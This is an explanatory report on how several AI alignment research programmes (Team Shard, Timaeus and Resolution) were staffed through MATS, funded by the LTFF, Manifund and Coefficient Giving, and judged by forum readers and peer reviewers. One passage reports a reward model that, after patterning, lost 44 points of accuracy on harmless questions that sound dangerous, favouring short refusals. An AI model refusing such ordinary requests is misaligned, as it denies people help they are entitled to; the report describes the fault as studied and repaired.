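Murfet and the other founders of Resolution acknowledge this limit. They write that singular learning theory might provide "the knobs" of training (when to intervene) but not the settings (how the model should behave). They hope to get the settings from scalable oversight, which uses methods such as debate between AIs to help people judge work they couldn't check unaided. Scalable oversight may also depend on learning theory, because a debate method with a safe ideal outcome is useless if training can't reach that outcome.

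The reward model experiment shows how easily patterning can go wrong, even when it targets only style. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and patterning cut accuracy on the Easy versions of these by 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Patterning had given these comparisons less weight, and restoring their normal weight recovered about two-thirds of the loss. A more detailed target with fifteen measurements avoided the collapse, but it improved RM-Bench Hard accuracy less and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. The researchers could find and repair the fault because the benchmark happened to include such questions.

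## Recruitment through mentorship schemes

Many of the people who worked on these three programmes entered the field through MATS. Lang and Hoogland were MATS scholars, and Turner ran the maze project there. MATS began in late 2021, when the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a small trial with Hubinger as the only mentor. In the last part of the trial, each participant took a piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post, from a list Hubinger had chosen and wrote a clearer and fuller version.

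### How MATS worked in 2022

The summer 2022 cohort had six mentors, including Hubinger and Wentworth. Applicants answered questions written by each mentor they wanted to work with. Successful applicants read about a research agenda online for four weeks, then spent two weeks on a trial project with a mentor. If that went well, they moved to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time research. Scholars received $6,000 for the online stages and $16,000 for the Berkeley stage, along with housing and office space. Mentors could recommend promising scholars for further funding.

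SERI (2022) believed that many capable people stayed out of alignment research because they didn't know any mentors, had nobody to discuss research with, couldn't afford to leave a job or didn't want to take the risk. A stipend and a shared house in Berkeley deal with most of these problems. This support would have helped the independent researcher who signed up to deliver food when his grant application failed.

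SERI considered mentors' time the scarcest resource and would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one. It also wanted to support many different agendas so that they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. But scholars were supposed to spend their first few months on their mentor's agenda, so the variety of research depended mostly on the choice of mentors.

When SERI (2022) announced a third cohort for that winter, the list of mentors had grown to seventeen, including Turner and Pope as well as Soares, who was about to publish his critique of their theory. Each agenda had its own "stream" of scholars. Applicants could also propose their own research, though SERI warned that this route would probably be more selective. The Long-Term Future Fund paid the stipends, and some scholars could stay on for another two months in Berkeley or London.

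### A winter in Berkeley

Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues at MATS published an account of its fifth cohort, which ran in the winter of 2023–24. Of 429 applicants, 63 (about 15%) took part. Acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show him their progress. He accepted 30 people into a month of remote training, and 10 of them went on to Berkeley.

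The account gives the number of mentors as 20 in its summary and 23 in the main text. Turner, Hoogland and Murfet were among them. Hoogland had been a MATS scholar a year earlier.

Scholars lived and worked at a renovated inn for about ten weeks. The median scholar reported two hours of contact with a mentor each week. Most also met a research manager, a staff member who helped them plan, tracked their progress and told the mentor about problems. This left mentors more time for the research itself, although some scholars still wanted more help from them. One scholar with a remote mentor described 20 to 30 minutes of calls a week, spent mostly on progress updates.

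The MATS stipend was $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour, down from $40 an hour the previous summer. MATS had asked former scholars for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35% said they would have come without a stipend. The lower rate allowed MATS to take about 18 more people. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that the survey couldn't include anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low.

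Halfway through, every scholar had to write a research plan explaining which danger from AI their project addressed and how it would help. Many reused parts of these plans in grant applications. Of the 42 scholars who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to continue their work, 30 received grants. MATS considered such grants when choosing scholars for a further phase of about four months, because someone outside MATS had assessed the research. It accepted 36 of the 50 who applied.

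A successful scholar therefore left with a project, a reference and often a grant. Publications took longer, and at the end of the programme more than 60% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety.

### Team Shard

Team Shard began in summer 2022 within Wentworth's stream. *Team Shard Status Report* lists Michael Einhorn, Pope and the post's author as the group's three core members. The group had several plans for testing whether agents learn to value the things that accompany reward.

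One test used an agent that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft, a game about collecting materials and building tools. At its best, the agent could make a diamond pickaxe in four minutes. Someone outside the group had given it a stack of diamonds at the start, and it still began by punching trees and making basic tools. This suggested that it valued the usual steps and not just the pickaxe, but training had also rewarded those steps, and the agent was so clumsy that it might have been making mistakes.

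The group then planned to use CoinRun, and later switched to language models playing text adventures. GPT-2 was too weak for this, because it invented actions such as successfully taking the gold out of a locked box. According to *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*, the group hoped to use a better model to learn how training produces values, get the model to write out its reasoning, and use both to give the model a chosen value. Researchers could then use that model to solve the rest of the alignment problem. A commenter replied that it would be much easier to start with toy models, since nobody yet knew what a value would look like inside a language model.

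That winter, Turner's own stream produced both the maze study and the steering work on GPT-2-XL. Turner and Cloud connect their main later papers with these cohorts:

| Cohort | Period | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Winter 2022–23 | The maze network; steering GPT-2-XL |
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | Gradient routing |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024–25 | Distillation for unlearning |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | Recontextualization |

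In Rocket and colleagues' survey, one mentor described the maze project and "the whole line of steering vectors" as the biggest result of mentoring at MATS. It's hard to know how much of this would have happened without the programme. Turner already had the idea for the maze project, but without it he probably couldn't have assembled a team of full-time researchers as quickly.

By 2026, Turner was meeting each scholar for about 45 minutes a week, and the team had a weekly lunch. Cloud met the scholars less regularly. Former members praise both mentors warmly, but Turner and Cloud chose these testimonials for a page inviting applications.

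The same page lists what some of them did next. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on steering, became a research lead at MIRI and later a senior director at the SL5 Task Force. Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, who worked on gradient routing, joined Anthropic, and Luke Marks joined Redwood Research. These careers show that a place on the team could lead to a job in the field, but they don't show how often it did.

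### The careers of Turner, Cloud and Pope

Cloud joined Team Shard as a scholar in summer 2024 and was its co-mentor by the start of the next cohort. Before joining, he had earned a doctorate in statistics and done applied research on reinforcement learning at Riot Games and Amazon, according to MATS. He also took a job at Anthropic, where he works on alignment.

After his postdoc in Berkeley, Turner became a research scientist at Google DeepMind and continued to mentor at MATS. He left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he explains that he objected to a contract giving the US military access to Google's AI without binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had written a 25-page proposal with alternative contract terms and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed it to senior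 policy staff. Turner says they did not give him an assessment before Google signed.

Turner concluded that society can't rely on employees with strong ethical views to restrain a company, and that it needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. His essay gives one side of the dispute, and he didn't see all of the company's internal discussions. He had not joined another AI company when he wrote it, and he still mentors Team Shard as an independent researcher.

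Pope took a more academic route, studying physics and applied mathematics at the University of Rochester and starting his doctorate at Oregon State in 2019. When he appeared on AXRP in 2023, his university research applied language-processing techniques to biological data, such as genetic material from mixtures of organisms. Shard theory was a separate interest. He was still a student when he became a MATS mentor.

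In September 2023, Pope won a $50,000 first prize in an essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, with an essay that extended his case against using evolution as a guide to AI. He was still working on his doctorate in February 2024, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. By then he put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%, and he worried more about people using AI to impose censorship or stop social change.

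### Training for singular learning theory

Timaeus drew people from both MATS and universities, and other mathematicians could get involved through its seminars and conferences. Once Hoogland and Murfet became MATS mentors, they could also take on new researchers through the programme each year.

This combination suited the subject, because ten weeks may be enough for a good programmer to run a steering experiment but is a short time to learn both algebraic geometry and machine learning.

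### From 429 applicants to 2,200

By the summer of 2026, about 2,200 people were applying to MATS for some 120 places. An unsigned analysis, apparently written within MATS, describes three stages of selection. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications, and about 600 people reached the final stage, in which mentors ranked the applicants to their own streams. About 5.5% of all applicants received offers.

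For experimental research, the score was

score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up 50% of the technical score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

Suppose a mathematician scores 90 out of 100 for research, 55 for technical skill and 80 for soft skills, for a weighted total of 76.3. A machine learning researcher with scores of 70, 74 and 80 gets 72.9. If the mathematician's research is in a distant field, the research score falls to 54 and the total to 58.3, well below the other applicant's. The mathematician might do better on the theory track, but an experimental track that favours relevant experience this strongly will tend to pick people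 who resemble the field's current researchers.

### What happened to former scholars

MATS says in an advertisement for its autumn 2025 applications that it has supported more than 450 researchers. It says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded organisations in the field that are still active, including Timaeus. MATS doesn't explain in the advertisement how it arrived at these figures.

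According to the unsigned analysis, 123 former scholars answered a voluntary survey in the third quarter of 2025, and engaged and successful people were more likely to reply. If MATS had supported about 450 people by then, roughly 27% responded. If 90% of those respondents worked in AI safety, the true share among all former scholars could be anywhere from about a quarter (if none of the others did) to 97% (if all of them did). Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

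A table of results for 106 of the respondents has other problems. It includes only four or six people from some cohorts. For the most recent cohort, it lists 94% under AI safety organisations and 100% under frontier laboratories, the companies building the most advanced AI. These categories overlap, so the percentages don't show how many people each kind of employer has hired. Publication rates are lower for the newest cohorts, which had less time to publish.

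Respondents also said how MATS had helped them:

| Benefit | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The analysis concludes that connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list", but skills received more mentions than any other single benefit. The three benefits that mainly help a person get hired did receive 75 mentions in total. MATS seems to work both as training and as a credential, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

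None of this shows how the same people would have done without MATS. When Rocket and colleagues asked scholars in 2023–24 what they would otherwise have been doing, 37% said alignment research, alone or with a mentor. Another 21% said they would have had a non-alignment job at a technology company. Mentors thought that 43 of the 56 scholars they assessed could write a lead-author paper for a top conference within a year, but they were predicting the success of people they had chosen.

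MATS could get better evidence by tracking the applicants it rejects. About 480 of those who reached the final stage in 2026 didn't receive an offer. Comparing those who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one would be imperfect, but it would remove much of the advantage that comes from picking promising people.

### Mentors' influence on the field

A programme of this size can also change what a field works on. Rocket and colleagues compared their roughly 60 scholars with the about 500 technical AI safety researchers worldwide at the time. They recognized that choosing too many mentors with one style of research could accidentally steer the field.

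Interpretability was the subject of 52% of the talks at the end of the MATS winter programme. Mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of networks' internal workings, accounted for 37%. MATS accepted that this was too much. It planned to choose fewer mentors in the area, support more work on other subjects such as evaluations and governance, and set up an advisory board to help select mentors.

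Mentors may also train people to repeat the mentors' ideas. The evidence from Team Shard is mixed. Its scholars adopted Turner's taste for new techniques, but most of their later papers don't depend on shard theory. Many mentors in the 2023–24 survey also said the programme had advanced their agendas less than they had hoped. MATS's earlier choice of mentors probably has more influence than the mentoring itself.

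Another objection is that MATS supplies staff to the companies whose technology it hopes to make safe. MATS says that more than 200 former scholars work at a group of organisations that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, government bodies and nonprofits, so the number at the companies is unclear. Replying to an open letter, MATS said it wanted to prepare people to join existing organisations as well as start new ones, and that some would go into academia, independent research or industry first. This explains the range of careers but doesn't answer the objection. Safety researchers at a company can study its most advanced models, but their work may also make those models more useful and easier to sell.

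### Fewer openings for beginners

Some organisations now think the field needs other kinds of people more than it needs researchers. Kairos, which recruits and trains people for AI safety, argued in April 2026 that generalists had become scarcer than researchers. New organisations need people to manage projects, hire staff and raise money. MATS has since added a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow.

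Resolution, the nonprofit that Timaeus's founders joined, wants experienced researchers and doesn't currently plan to hire or develop people who still need "substantial mentorship". Resolution admits that this could reduce opportunities for beginners, partly because it may recruit senior people who would otherwise have led new teams. Its founders say they are interested in ways for the wider field to create positions for younger researchers with their own agendas.

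The organisation still has some involvement in training through its co-founder Alex Holness-Tofts, who mentors a MATS stream open to people starting research organisations. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* mentions work on a fellows programme as a possible project. His stream offers help with strategy and hiring, but founders who want guidance on their research have to find another mentor.

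## How the work was funded

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which paid many MATS scholars to continue their research, also supported Turner and several of his collaborators. It collects donations for work on humanity's long-term prospects. A manager assesses each application and adjusts the budget, and two senior people then review the amount. The fund made 327 grants worth about $12.2 million between January 2022 and April 2023, according to its report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It accepted 37% of applications in that period, with a median response time of 29 days.

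### Grants to individuals

The table lists LTFF grants to people in the three programmes, including Turner's grants for earlier research.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Alex Turner | $30,000 | When AI designs seek power |
| 2021 | Alex Turner | $30,000 | How AI can avoid side effects |
| 2022 | Alex Turner | $31,500 | Extra pay for a year at CHAI |
| September 2022 | Logan Smith | $40,000 | Six months of shard theory |
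| October 2022 | David Udell | $100,000 | A year of research with Team Shard |
| February 2023 | Liam Carroll | $8,000 | Six weeks writing about singular learning theory |
| March 2023 | Turner's team of five | $115,411 | The maze network and steering vectors |
| April 2023 | Alex Turner | $220,000 | A year of shard theory and interpretability |

Bergal and colleagues do not mention a grant to Pope, but 52 grantees, who received a total of $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Pope's essay prize came from another funder, Open Philanthropy.

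Oliver Habryka, who assessed Turner's $220,000 grant, disagreed strongly with Turner's research directions and wasn't very excited about shard theory. He still thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had found more of interest than Habryka expected in directions he had thought would be fruitless. Habryka wanted to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong, even more than work whose effects he could predict. He considered steering vectors an obvious thing to try that might help. According to the fund's page on the grant, *Alexander Turner*, Turner's mentoring of other researchers also counted in his favour.

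This is a sensible way to fund research when nobody knows which direction is right. But it depends on a manager knowing the applicant's work well, and few newcomers have three earlier grants and years of forum posts for a manager to review.

The LTFF often offered about 70% of what a person would earn in industry. Habryka thought self-employed people should get roughly 20–40% more than employees, to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. For someone who could earn $240,000 in industry, applying both rules with the midpoint increase of 30% gives $218,400 (0.7 × $240,000 × 1.3), which is close to Turner's grant.

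Managers also compared grants with each other. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one manager said he had a rough idea of a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If a breakeven grant costs $20,000, a $100,000 grant should do more good than five of them.

### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had become major donors to this kind of work, collapsed in November 2022. The LTFF raised its standards at the end of that year because the whole field had less money. It would have turned down 28% of its earlier 2022 grants under the new standards. It later put on hold about 40% of the grants that met the new standards. By July 2023 it had just under $1 million in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month.

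At the same time, applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. Habryka wondered whether the fund should pay people much less, and accept losing some of them, so that it could survive the next shock.

Over the next eleven months, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, the fund accepted only 19% of applications and paid out $5.4 million in 141 grants. Its spending fell from about $760,000 a month to $490,000, mostly because it made fewer grants, while the average grant stayed at around $37,000–38,000. Turner's largest grant came after the collapse, which suggests that people with a strong record were less likely to lose funding than those the managers ranked just above the old cutoff.

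FTX also exposed how few sources of money there were. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and also employed Bergal, the fund's chair. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, had given the LTFF $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021* (2021). An applicant rejected by one funder could try another, but the money might come from the same donor.

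### What six months' pay allows

Suppose a researcher has a six-month grant and allows a month for the next funding decision. To avoid a gap in pay, the researcher has to reapply by the end of the fifth month, using results from the first four or five. A rejection would then arrive just as the money runs out. Applying earlier leaves time to find something else, but with fewer results to show. Writing the application may take only a day, as Wentworth found, but the deadline affects which projects are worth starting.

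Carroll turned his thesis into forum posts in six weeks, and a few months can be enough for a steering experiment, so short grants can suit this kind of work. They also make it easy to change direction. Smith received $40,000 in January 2022 to build language-model tools for alignment researchers, and another $40,000 eight months later for shard theory. But short grants are a poor fit for a theory that takes years to develop. The LTFF made an exception for Kosoy, giving her $100,000 to cover half her pay for two years while MIRI covered the other half.

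Grants don't come with the office, health insurance or administrative help that an employer provides. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 for six months to study the internal workings of small reinforcement-learning agents. The manager assessing his application thought people usually got more done in an organisation, so he also encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs. Bloom got the grant partly because the manager expected those jobs to be hard to get.

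Timaeus began with a six-month project too. In their 2023 proposal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, the founders planned to finish their study of phase transitions in the toy model that compresses six numbers into two, and then do the same for induction heads. They also promised a confidential assessment of whether the research could help people build more powerful AI. By the end, they expected to have enough evidence "to confirm that DevInterp is a viable research program".

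That wording makes success sound too likely for a six-month test. The plan was still realistic, partly because the toy-model study had already begun. Short grants favour projects like this, where the applicants have done some of the work before receiving funding.

### How Timaeus grew

Manifund gives budgets to people it calls regrantors, who each decide which projects to support. Manifund (2025) mostly doesn't invite existing grantmakers, because it wants people who can spot projects that other funders would miss. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025.

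Timaeus received its first $143,000 through regranting in August 2023, from Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so he didn't need a long application to judge Hoogland's ability. Such personal knowledge helps regrantors move quickly, but it also gives a large advantage to people with the right contacts. Hoogland later said the money let the team start months earlier.

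That autumn, Timaeus received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises applications and evaluations for donors, who then decide where to give. In its main method, the S-Process, several evaluators estimate how much good each additional sum would do at each organisation, and software combines their estimates. SFF expects to distribute $20–40 million in 2026.

Even with this money, Timaeus had only enough in February 2024 to last until October. It paid its six employees well below the usual rates in AI safety and expected to lose excellent researchers if that continued. In a later request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for enough to keep it running for about a year instead of the remaining six months. Its first proposal was to test a research agenda, whereas this one emphasised "immediate, real-world safety concerns".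 Funders' interest in quick results may have influenced that emphasis, although Timaeus had already said it was impatient to apply its theory to alignment.

Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, followed with grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the conservative watchdog site InfluenceWatch. Coefficient Giving's staff choose grants full time. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) says its early AI safety grants went mainly to training schemes and new research centres, with a lot of freedom to try different approaches. By 2025, Timaeus was advertising salaries of $70,000 to $140,000.

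The order of these grants is typical of a risky project. People who knew the founders gave first, and the largest funder joined after there were results. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes a problem with this sequence that it calls "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay, hoping to save its own money. A commenter recalled that some SFF evaluators were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to do so. He suggested that a large funder's grant should include money to repay the small funder who gave first, which would reward early support.

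Manifund also calculated what its first grant would have earned if Timaeus had been a company. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divided that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. That gives a return of about 53 times, which would make the original $143,000 grant worth $7.6 million.

This is a weak measure of success. Investors profit when a company becomes more valuable, but a large grant has not yet produced anything useful. If Resolution's research fails, the early grant will have helped direct a lot of money to the wrong place. The 20% is a guess, and 5% would give a return of 13 times. Manifund also chose this example after it had succeeded, while raising money for more regranting. Hoogland's simpler claim that the grant saved months is better evidence that it was useful.

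### The founding of Resolution

In June 2026, the leaders of Timaeus and members of the AISI team that ran the £30 million Alignment Project announced a new nonprofit, Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, took the same role at Sequent. He had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and helped develop the method of training language models on human judgements. The other founders were Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, and Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI.

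Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution, because a friend had recently launched a company called Sequent that checks software by mathematical proof. The new name refers to a method of proof in logic and to the resolution of singularities, the subject of Hironaka's theorem.

Manifund describes the change as Timaeus merging into Resolution. The founders didn't explain in their launch post what would happen to Timaeus as a legal entity. The job site Simplify attributes the grant announcement of 9 July to "Timaeus Research Inc.", so Resolution may be using the same company, though a job site's listing is weak evidence.

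The $160 million Resolution grant came from Coefficient Giving, and Manifund calls it that funder's largest for AI safety. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the organisation needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, which must have taken place by the end of May, before the public launch. The typical LTFF applicant had waited about four weeks for a decision on a far smaller sum.

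Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley. Sixty people at an average of $400,000 a year each would cost $24 million a year, which the guaranteed money would cover for four and a half years. But the founders expect most of their impact to come from automating research, so they also plan to spend heavily on AI models and on computers for small and medium-sized experiments.

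### The case for a large organisation

The founders argue that no small group working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. They think superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years, which leaves little time for ideas to spread between separate groups. Two groups that exchange ideas every six months get only six exchanges in three years, while people in the same building can talk every day.

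Their record supports part of this argument. Small teams have influenced companies with simple techniques, as Turner's did with steering, but patterning and the LLC are much harder to adopt. That doesn't show that the theorists were held back by their small size, because there has been no large theory organisation to compare them with, and patterning might be difficult to use at any scale.

The argument from automation is stronger. Resolution wants AI models to suggest and test many ideas, using theory and experiments as two separate ways to reject bad ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 ideas are good, and each test passes 90% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad. After one test, 9 good ideas and 18 bad ones remain, so a third are good. After a second, independent test, about 8 good ideas and 4 bad ones remain, so just over two-thirds are good.

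The benefit depends on the tests failing in different ways. If a theorist and an experimenter share a false assumption, a bad idea may pass both. The founders acknowledge that some errors will be very hard to catch and that they aren't confident automation will work in time. Running many such tests would still require engineers and compute that a group of six could hardly afford.

A single organisation can also pay once for security that several research teams use. This matters because companies may keep their best models from the public for long periods, and may share them only with outside groups that can protect them. Donors can also give a very large sum to one organisation more easily than they can divide it among many. Resolution's original target was $100–150 million, and it hopes to raise at least ten times as much if the first work succeeds.

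The founders chose to stay outside the laboratories, although joining one could have given them models, security and a better view of how companies train their systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed this independence, writing in *Import AI 461* that such organisations can raise the alarm if they think the leading laboratories are doing something dangerous.

They won't be completely independent, because their automation relies on models the companies control. The founders also expect a lot of new money for AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Resolution doesn't have to accept such money, but its hopes of raising more than a billion dollars could make it harder to refuse.

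### The risks of concentration

Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder. A refusal of further funding could affect dozens of people and several research agendas at once, whereas for a researcher on a six-month grant it might mean having to find another job. The grant is large enough to make this risk less urgent, and the founders want to add other funders after they have shown results.

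The conditions on the $52 million also give Resolution a financial reason to recruit the scarce senior researchers who might otherwise lead new groups. A theorist who joins Resolution may be more productive there, but the field could lose a separate team with its own ideas.

Resolution's federated structure is meant to preserve some of this variety. A few research directors will have substantial control over their own research, hiring and team culture. But they will all report to Irving and depend on the same budget, so the structure protects them better from daily interference than from a change in the organisation's priorities.

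Resolution will also use a small part of the guaranteed money to fund outside alignment research and shared services. That could help groups that larger funders overlook. But Resolution would then be judging groups whose staff it might want to hire, and it hasn't said how much it will give away. If it keeps its promises to publish openly and to recommend smaller groups to funders, that may help more than the grants.

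On balance, paying for shared compute and security through one organisation makes sense. Having a large share of the field's senior theorists work for one employer is harder to justify, especially while nobody knows which of their ideas will succeed. Coefficient Giving could reduce that risk by continuing to fund rival groups directly.

The first large addition to the research staff was a team of five working in MIRI's older tradition of research on the theory of minds. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would continue that style of research. The LTFF had supported Gillen and Hänni when they were starting out. It gave Gillen $40,000 in October 2022 to continue his MATS research, and five months later it gave Hänni and three colleagues $167,480 for theirs.

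Gillen's announcement that he was joining Resolution tests whether its federated structure can accommodate disagreement. He thinks work to delay or stop the race towards superintelligence is generally more important than technical research, including his own. He stressed that joining did not mean he endorsed everything the organisation does. He had worried that its work on automation might improve AI capabilities, but his best guess was that it would only use capabilities that already existed. Resolution plans to publish some of its internal discussions on the subject.

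It has since advertised philosophy posts too, in Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. Gillen's team will recruit more experienced researchers first and plans to take on interns and junior researchers later, which the founders did not plan to do at launch.

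## How the work was judged

When Habryka assessed Turner's largest grant, he relied mostly on his own opinion of Turner's earlier work. Forum readers, academic reviewers and AI companies judged the same research for other purposes, and they often disagreed about which parts were good.

### Votes and comments

Posts gain karma quickly, and readers give it to whatever they enjoy. On 1 April 2023, Turner posted a joke "definitive confirmation" of shard theory, which scored 166. In the same count, Chan's careful appraisal of the theory had 138 and Lang's had 85. The first maze post scored 312, while the follow-up that checked its statistics scored 44. The post announcing the finished maze paper that October scored 69 and received no comments.

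The GPT-2-XL steering post did better than any of these, with 414 karma and 97 comments. One reader called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen and said it lowered their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 1%. By 25 May, less than two weeks after the post, the same reader had decided that training models on human feedback was more impressive in some ways. Turner was unsure whether steering would ever do more than change a model's style.

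The comments were a better test than the score because some readers ran experiments. Turner's team had tried for about an hour to make GPT-2-XL speak French and failed. One reader got the small version of GPT-2 to produce French, although it was mostly nonsense. Another reader doubted that "Love" had to be paired with "Hate" and, in a blind trial, judged the unpaired version more loving 15 times and the paired version 12 times. Such checks can expose a weak claim within days, but only if someone happens to be interested enough to run them.

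### LessWrong's annual review

In the annual review, readers reassess posts after a year or more. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists 5,330 posts from 2022. A post needed two preliminary votes before anyone could review it, and at least one written review to reach the final vote. Only 168 posts reached it. Voters could then rate a post good, important or extremely important, for 1, 4 or 9 points. The results were out by 28 February 2024, when *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) introduced a permanent page for each year's top fifty posts.

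The places for 2023 come from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*.

| Post | Year | Place |
|---|---|---|
| "Reward is not the optimization target" | 2022 | 5th |
| "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems" | 2022 | 13th |
| "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" | 2022 | 44th |
| "The shard theory of human values" | 2022 | 49th |
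| Soares's critique of the diamond plan | 2022 | 117th |
| "Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome" | 2022 | 146th |
| "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector" | 2023 | 18th |
| "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick" | 2023 | 42nd |
| "Towards Developmental Interpretability" | 2023 | 53rd |

The review's ranking of the posts differed from their karma. In the sequence by Pope and colleagues, the main shard theory post had 261 karma by November 2025, almost twice as much as the post on inner and outer alignment, but finished 36 places lower in the review. Readers seem to have found Turner's criticism of older ideas more useful than the theory he offered instead. One reviewer thought the post on reward meandered, but credited it with finally making the point clear and ranked it among the best of the year. Voters put the genome argument near the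 bottom about eight months before Turner lost much of his confidence in it, though they may have just found the subject less important.

A high ranking doesn't mean that voters agreed with a post. First place for 2022 went to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", and third place went to a post written in partial disagreement with him.

A post can also miss the vote for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports that 209 of the 6,264 posts from 2023 received a review and a positive vote total. The maze post doesn't appear in the ranking despite its 312 karma. Pope's prize-winning essay on evolution ranked only 127th.

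The review's results depend partly on karma, because LessWrong weighted the votes for 2023 and 2024 by each user's strong-vote power, which grows with karma. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports 363 voters, of whom only 135 cast six or more votes. The ranking is a reasonable guide to what active, established members still find valuable, but they can vote for a post without repeating its experiments.

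### Peer review and the steering papers

Soon after the GPT-2-XL post appeared, a commenter reported that a reading group at DeepMind had discussed it and wondered why there was no preprint. Turner's team was already working with Gavin Leech, then at the University of Bristol, to turn the post into a conference paper. The first version, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), came out that August. Leech records spending 190 hours on the paper.

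In the October 2024 version, Turner and colleagues added a seventh author and changed the title to "Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering". They also claimed the best results to date on reducing toxicity and on making negative reviews positive, but withdrew both claims in a later version for ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Leech's website has a copy under the old title, *Activation Addition*. This version includes new side-by-side tests, one of which uses posts from /pol/, a message board notorious for abuse.

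| Method | Negative reviews made positive | Disfluency | Toxicity on /pol/ | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.0% | 18.5 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
| Written instructions | 24.6% | 18.4 | not given | not given |
| Activation Addition | 34.9% | 29.3 | 0.305 | 48.0 |
| Best rival | 45.9% | 17.5 | 0.205 | 18.7 |

Activation Addition beat written instructions at changing sentiment. But the best competing method, which does arithmetic on language models' outputs and adds a classifier, was more effective in both tests and produced much more fluent text. Turner and colleagues explain that stronger methods had appeared since their earlier tests and that the /pol/ results showed their method wasn't reliably better across datasets. It's unclear whether reviewers asked for the new tests, but writing for a conference at least gave the team a reason to make comparisons that forum readers hadn't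 demanded. Leech lists the paper as a preprint.

The version of steering that averages over many pairs of prompts had more success. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, published the paper on it by Panickssery and colleagues in August 2024 and gave it an Outstanding Paper Award. Forum voters later ranked an earlier steering post by Panickssery only 168th for 2023. In 2025, ACL also published *Steering off Course*, which reports that steering brought no improvement in many models and sometimes made them worse.

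Peer review is useful for developmental interpretability because reviewers can check a proof without running a model. But they can't establish that a theorem about Bayesian learning also applies to gradient descent, and most of the programme's value for alignment depends on that.

### The dispute over credit

After Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude" made activation engineering briefly famous, Turner complained on the forum that researchers in the growing field weren't citing the maze and GPT-2-XL papers enough. He said he had bet on the idea as early as January 2023. He gave no citation counts and named no papers that should have cited his, so the complaint is hard to check.

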